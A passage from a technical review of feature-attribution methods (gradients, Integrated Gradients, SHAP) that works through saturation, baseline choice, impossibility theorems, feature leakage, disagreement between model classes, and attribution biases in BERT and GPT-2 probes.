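because the slope is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. Occlusion also returns 1. SmoothGrad helps only if its noise is wide enough to reach the slope. With a standard deviation of 0.5, about 2% of the noisy copies fall below $x = 1$, so the average gradient is about 0.02. With a standard deviation of 1, it is 0.16.

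A smooth function can saturate too. Sarpong and Commey give the example of $1 - e^{-5x}$, which rises by 0.993 between 0 and 1 but has a gradient of only 0.034 at 1.

Integrated Gradients can still miss the slope if the software takes too few steps. At $x = 100$, the first function has a nonzero slope only in the first 1% of the path. A program that computes the gradient at the midpoints of 20 equal steps starts at $x = 2.5$ and returns an attribution of 0 instead of 1. Users can catch this error by checking whether the attributions add up to the difference in output between the input and the baseline.

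Saturation is more likely when an input contains more evidence than the model needs. If a small patch of snow is enough for a classifier to predict "wolf", the gradient may be close to zero at every snow pixel in a photograph full of snow. This may have contributed to Saliency's low score on the wolves, although Colin and colleagues did not test it.

A confident classifier also has small gradients if the software explains its probability. With two classes, the gradient of the probability $p$ is $p(1-p)$ times the gradient of the log odds. This factor is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$. It shrinks the gradients for all features equally, so the heatmap of a single image looks the same once the software rescales it. But if raw attributions were compared between images, the features of the confident prediction would look less important.

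### A reference input that hides the object

With a black reference, Integrated Gradients always gives black pixels a score of zero, so it can miss dark objects entirely. Suppose a classifier detects dark objects on light backgrounds with $f = b - o$, where $b$ is the brightness of the background and $o$ is the brightness of the object, both on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). For a black object on a white background, the output is 1.

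| Reference | Attribution of object | Attribution of background |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 1 |
| White | 1 | 0 |
| Mid-grey | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The attributions add up to 1 in every row, so they pass the check that catches a poor approximation. But someone who saw only the map with the black reference would conclude that the classifier ignored the object. Occlusion with black patches has the same problem.

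When a classifier computes $o - b$ on a dataset of white objects against black backgrounds, the black reference assigns all the attribution to the object. The resulting map looks right, although the classifier uses the background just as much. The same reference can therefore seem to work on one dataset and fail on another, even though it is equally one-sided on both.

Unlike most failures in this field, this one can be predicted before computing an attribution map. Sarpong and Commey also cite work by Sturmfels and colleagues in which switching from a zero reference to an average reference reversed the sign of most features' attributions for the same input.

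### What complete and linear methods cannot reveal

Integrated Gradients avoids saturation by using the model's behaviour far from the input, but that can hide its behaviour nearby. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved how severe this problem can be for any method with two properties that SHAP and Integrated Gradients share:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to the change in output from the reference. SHAP usually averages over many reference inputs from the training data, while Integrated Gradients usually has only one.
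- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

Suppose a user wants to know how the output changes when feature $j$ moves by up to $\delta$ from its current value. The user has two possibilities in mind, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls", and has to choose between them from the attributions alone. The theorem makes two assumptions:

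- The feature can take values beyond this interval on both sides, and some reference inputs have such values.
- The model could be any function that behaves in one of the two ways inside the interval and is made of two linear pieces outside it. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size can represent such functions.

Under these assumptions, every rule for choosing between the two possibilities satisfies

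$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Specificity is the lowest probability that the rule is right across all models that behave in the first way, and sensitivity is the same minimum for models that behave in the second way. No rule based on the attributions has a better worst case than a coin toss, which scores 0.5 on both.

The proof changes the model outside the interval until the attribution takes any chosen value. Four functions of one feature illustrate this at $x = 2$, with 0 as the reference. With one feature and one reference, completeness alone determines the attribution, $f(2) - f(0)$, so SHAP and Integrated Gradients agree.

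| Model | $f(0)$ | $f(1)$ | $f(2)$ | Attribution at 2 | Slope at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x/2$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| $1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $2x - 3\max(0, x - 1)$ | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| $x - 2\max(0, x - 1)$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The feature has an attribution of 1 in three models, but increasing the feature raises the output of one, leaves the output of another unchanged and lowers the output of the third. In the fourth model, the feature has an attribution of 0 even though the output is sensitive to it. A loan applicant therefore can't conclude from a positive attribution that a higher income would help, and a developer can't conclude from an attribution of zero that the model ignores a watermark.

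Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival. The theorem shows that this inference is not guaranteed to hold, but it doesn't show that the study's conclusions were wrong. A guarantee would have to cover even the worst model in a large class, and training may rarely produce such a model.

To address this objection, the paper also considers an average case. For models of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, it states that the attribution at $x = 1$ and the slope have different signs between 25% and 50% of the time. The calculation works if the reference values average zero, a condition missing from the proposition in the main text. With $n = 2$ and a single reference at 0.9, the signs differ less than 1% of the time, so how often attributions mislead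 depends heavily on how far the reference is from the input.

### Tests on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues then trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For 20 inputs per dataset, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They checked whether the attributions predicted which way the output moved, and whether they identified the features the output was sensitive to. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on the images.

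The direction test is flawed because it treats a higher attribution as a sign that raising the feature raises the output. If a linear model has a coefficient of 3 for a feature that averages 1, SHAP gives the feature −3 when its value is 0, even though raising it would raise the output. On a linear model with coefficients of both signs, the test would be wrong for about half of the inputs. A user who divided the SHAP value by the feature's difference from its average would always get the direction right.

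This may also explain why Integrated Gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the reference than with its average. No feature can be below its minimum, so the difference from the reference is never negative and can't reverse the sign. The theorem doesn't have this flaw, since it covers every rule, including rules that use the input and the reference. The image results are also hard to apply to heatmaps, because the experiment tested ten individual pixels per image, while people look at whole regions.

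Some cases escape the theorem. Linear models do, because they cannot bend outside the interval. The gradient also escapes it for sufficiently small changes, since it depends only on the model's behaviour at the input. For larger changes, a user can simply run the model on altered inputs. If the output can't change faster than a rate $L$, then $n$ random queries detect a change of at least $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$ with probability

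$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

and never raise a false alarm. With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five queries reach 92% for a single feature. For ten features that vary together, such as the pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues put the number at roughly 20,000. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features, so this works for a particular suspicion but not for a search through a whole image.

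The theorem does not explain why attribution maps failed on the foxes. Colin and colleagues tested six methods, and only Integrated Gradients is complete and linear for every model, but the other five did not help either.

### Ordinary and adversarially trained networks

Two networks with the same architecture can have very different gradients if their training differs. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) compares ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones. Adversarial training alters each training image slightly, in whatever way most increases the network's error, so that the network learns to resist such changes.

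They adapted the remove-and-retrain test of Hooker and colleagues. They kept only the $k$% of pixels with the largest gradients, trained a new network on the result, and did the same with the $k$% that had the smallest gradients. The score is the difference in accuracy:

$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy with top } k\% - \text{accuracy with bottom } k\%$$

A positive score means that large gradients mark the more informative pixels, and a random ranking scores zero on average.

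For ordinary networks, the score was positive on photographs of house numbers and about zero on small pictures of clothing. On CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, it was negative when $k$ was below 40%, so the pixels with the *smallest* gradients were more informative. The architectures also differed, with simple fully connected networks for house numbers and clothing and ResNets for the other two datasets. Adversarially trained networks had positive scores on all four datasets. With three other convolutional architectures and $k = 20\%$, ordinary training gave scores of about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points, while adversarial training gave about 15.

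Retraining tests may misjudge what the original network used, so Shah and colleagues also built a dataset in which they knew which part of each image determined the label. Each BlockMNIST image has two blocks, one above the other in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label, and the other contains a pattern of lines that is the same for both classes. Ordinary networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blacking out the pattern almost never changed their predictions. Yet their gradients highlighted both blocks, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

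When Shah and colleagues trained ordinary networks on images with the digit always at the top, the gradients highlighted only the digit. The method, architectures and digits were the same as before, and only the layout had changed. The networks had learned to rely on position, since their accuracy fell to about 55% when the digit moved to the bottom. This experiment is the clearest evidence in this literature that a dataset can make an attribution method succeed or fail through its effect on the trained model.

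The gradient highlights the block without a digit because a digit *could* appear there. Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage. For example, suppose an input has five positions, one of which holds the label, 1 or −1, while the others hold 0. The model $f = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$ classifies every input correctly. For the input $(0, 0, 1, 0, 0)$, its gradient is 1 at all five positions, because a signal at any of them would change the output. The gradient correctly describes the model's sensitivity, but it does not show that the evidence in this input is at the third position. Shah and colleagues prove that an ideal classifier with one very wide hidden layer can have the same equal gradients, and they observed this behavior in networks with 10,000 hidden units.

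Gradient × Input solves the five-position example because it multiplies the gradients at the four empty positions by zero. It may fail on BlockMNIST, where the uninformative block contains lines. Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, Occlusion, Guided Backprop and layer-wise relevance propagation also highlighted that block. Some of this attribution may be accurate, since the lines can affect a class's score without changing the prediction.

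The same example suggests why adversarial training helps. If an adversary can change each position by 0.35, it can change the sum by 1.75, enough to reverse the sign. A network can resist this by ignoring any value smaller than 0.35, and its gradient at the empty positions is then zero. However, the adversarially trained networks were less accurate on unaltered images. Adversarial training also produces a different model, so it can't explain a network that someone already uses.

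### Models that agree on the label

The type of model also affects attributions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 tabular datasets, then compared their SHAP values on the roughly 68% of inputs that all five models labelled the same way. The average rank correlation was 0.68 between pairs of tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression.

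On census income data, SHAP mostly attributed XGBoost's predictions to marital status, relationship and occupation, and the logistic regression's predictions to education, sex and age. Someone looking for sex bias could reach opposite conclusions from the two models, even for people they labeled the same way.

A further comparison included neural networks:

| Pair of models | Average rank correlation | Share of pairs below 0.5 |
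|---|---|---|
| Two linear | 0.83 | 6.7% |
| Two tree-based | 0.72 | 10.0% |
| Two neural | 0.55 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree-based | 0.53 | 40.1% |
| Neural and tree-based | 0.51 | 48.8% |
| Linear and neural | 0.51 | 46.9% |

Thackshanaramana describes the models as equivalent in their predictions, but the models agree only on the label. One may give a loan applicant a 51% risk of default and the other 99%. SHAP values divide up these scores, so two different functions should usually get different attributions, and both sets can be faithful. The results don't show that SHAP fails, but they are a reason not to use one model's attributions to learn about the data, as is also the case when columns are correlated.

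Some of the gap may also come from how the software computed SHAP. The study used an exact algorithm for the trees but 1,000 random samples for the logistic regression, which is few for the largest dataset's 856 features. Agreement between trees and linear models was lower on datasets with more features, which is consistent with sampling error. With LIME, which the study tried on five datasets, the gap between the two kinds of pairs was 0.08, compared with 0.26 for SHAP.

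The evidence the study calls "central" is weaker than it appears. The SHAP rankings of two XGBoost models trained on the same data with different random seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000, with no variation. The seeds probably had no effect, as in Caraker and colleagues' runs without random sampling. If so, the experiment compared a model with itself and did not measure how much two different tree-based models normally disagree. In the table, two neural networks disagree almost as often as a linear and a tree-based model do, so the type of model is only part of the explanation.

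Thackshanaramana also claims, in a theorem, that the gap comes from interactions between features and vanishes without them. But trees and linear models can differ even without interactions. If the label depends on $x_1^2 + x_2$ and $x_1$ is symmetric around zero, a linear model gives $x_1$ a weight of about zero, while a tree can learn that both high and low values matter.

### Word and position preferences in language models

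With text, some attributions favour certain words or positions even when these carry no information about the label. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained two language models, BERT and the newer ModernBERT, on sequences of 20 words or punctuation marks with random labels. Since neither the words nor their order could predict the label, they reasoned that an unbiased method would pick each position and each word as the most important about equally often. They measured how far six attribution methods, each applied to ten training runs, departed from this even distribution.

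The methods were biased in different ways. On sequences of full stops and commas, the plain gradient for ModernBERT strongly favoured the first position, while Integrated Gradients was more even across positions but favoured full stops over commas. Attributions for BERT mostly favoured the end of the text. Whichever model showed stronger position preferences showed weaker word preferences, and the newer model was not less biased overall. These biases are another way two architectures can differ, as BERT and RoBERTa did in the experiments of Edin and colleagues.

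When labels are random, an uneven distribution of attributions misrepresents the data but may still describe the model accurately. A network that learned nothing useful still computes an output, and the first word may affect that output more than the others. Kamp and colleagues allow for this by treating the bias as a result of the method, the model and the random seed together. They argue that some methods must add their own bias, because different methods give different results for the same model. But the gradient and Integrated Gradients measure different things, so their results can differ without either being biased. Kamp and colleagues also found that the method that differed most from the rest was the most biased. That is a reason to suspect an outlier, but several methods can also share an error.

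### SHAP inside a language model

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested attributions of a language model's internal features by changing those features directly. They used GPT-2 Small, from 2019, and a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a long list of features, most of which are zero for any given text. They trained a separate classifier, called a probe, to predict the sentiment of film reviews from 32,768 such features, and applied SHAP to the probe. Then they increased one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measured the shift in the model's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word.

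Across 116 features, the size of the SHAP values correlated weakly with the size of the measured effects, at 0.26 for a linear probe and 0.28 for a small neural probe. SHAP did not predict the direction of the effects (correlations of −0.05 and −0.16, neither significant). The linear probe's weights predicted direction better, with a correlation of 0.41. For the neural probe, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input correlated much more strongly with one another (0.42 to 0.80) than with the measured effects.

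SHAP explained the probe's sentiment predictions, while the intervention measured what affects GPT-2's next-word predictions. The low correlations therefore do not show that SHAP misdescribed the probe. A probe can rely on a feature that GPT-2 hardly uses, in which case even a perfect attribution for the probe would be wrong about GPT-2. The agreement among methods is less surprising because they all explained the same probe.

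The failure on direction has a simpler explanation for the linear probe. If $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$, its average SHAP value over the scored reviews is

$$w_j\,\big(\bar{x}_j^{\text{scored}} - \bar{x}_j^{\text{background}}\big)$$

The two averages come from random samples of similar reviews, so their difference is close to zero and its sign is largely due to chance. Averaging removes the weight's direction. When Xie and Al-Moubayed used the SHAP values of individual reviews instead, the correlation with direction was positive but still small, at 0.14 among the active features.

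They also tested attributions on sentences they had edited, so they knew what had changed. Attributions identified the affected features fairly well when the researchers added a sentiment clause to a neutral sentence (0.79, where 0.5 is chance), but not when they deleted a sentiment word (0.52). Zhou and colleagues saw the same asymmetry with watermarks, whose presence was easier to highlight than their absence.

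### Are the failures mismatched questions?

To explain such failures in general, Sarpong and Commey classify attribution methods by five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, the reference input, the path from the reference to the input, the kind of perturbation, and the rule for passing scores back through a network. Different choices correspond to different questions about the model, so two methods can disagree without either being wrong. For $f = x_1x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, Integrated Gradients gives each feature 0.5 if the reference is $(0, 0)$. If the reference is $(1, 0)$, it gives $x_1$ 0 and $x_2$ 1, because only $x_2$ differs between the reference and the input. Sarpong and Commey consider this dependence on the reference a failure only if researchers don't state which reference they used, or if they present the result as the only correct one.

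In several of the cases above, the method measures something other than what the user wants to know. A zero gradient on a saturated feature correctly shows that small changes to the feature don't affect the output, but a user who wants to know the effect of removing the feature needs a different method. In BlockMNIST, the gradient shows where a change would matter, while users want to know where the evidence is.

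But the account does not by itself explain why the gradient worked when the digit was always at the top, because the choices behind the method were the same in both versions of the dataset. When the digit is always at the top, the places where a change would matter are also the places where the evidence is, so the gradient gives the right answer even if it doesn't match the user's question. A mismatch between method and question can therefore go unnoticed on one dataset and show up on another, and researchers can predict this only if they know something about the model as well as the method.

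Stating the choices also doesn't solve the problem that Bilodeau and colleagues identified. Even if a bank reports the reference, the path and every other setting of Integrated Gradients, an applicant can't infer from the attribution whether a higher income would help. SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both requirements of Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, which shows that satisfying them doesn't guarantee an answer to this kind of question. Sarpong and Commey incorrectly describe the theorem as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

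Other failures are plain errors, such as an integral with too few steps or a SHAP estimate from too few samples. The account also risks explaining too much, since anyone can describe a failure afterwards as the right answer to some other question. It is testable only if researchers write down both the question and a result that would count as a wrong answer before they compute the attributions. Even then, it covers only what an attribution shows about the model. People may still be unable to learn a rule about two similar foxes from a map that answers exactly the question they asked.
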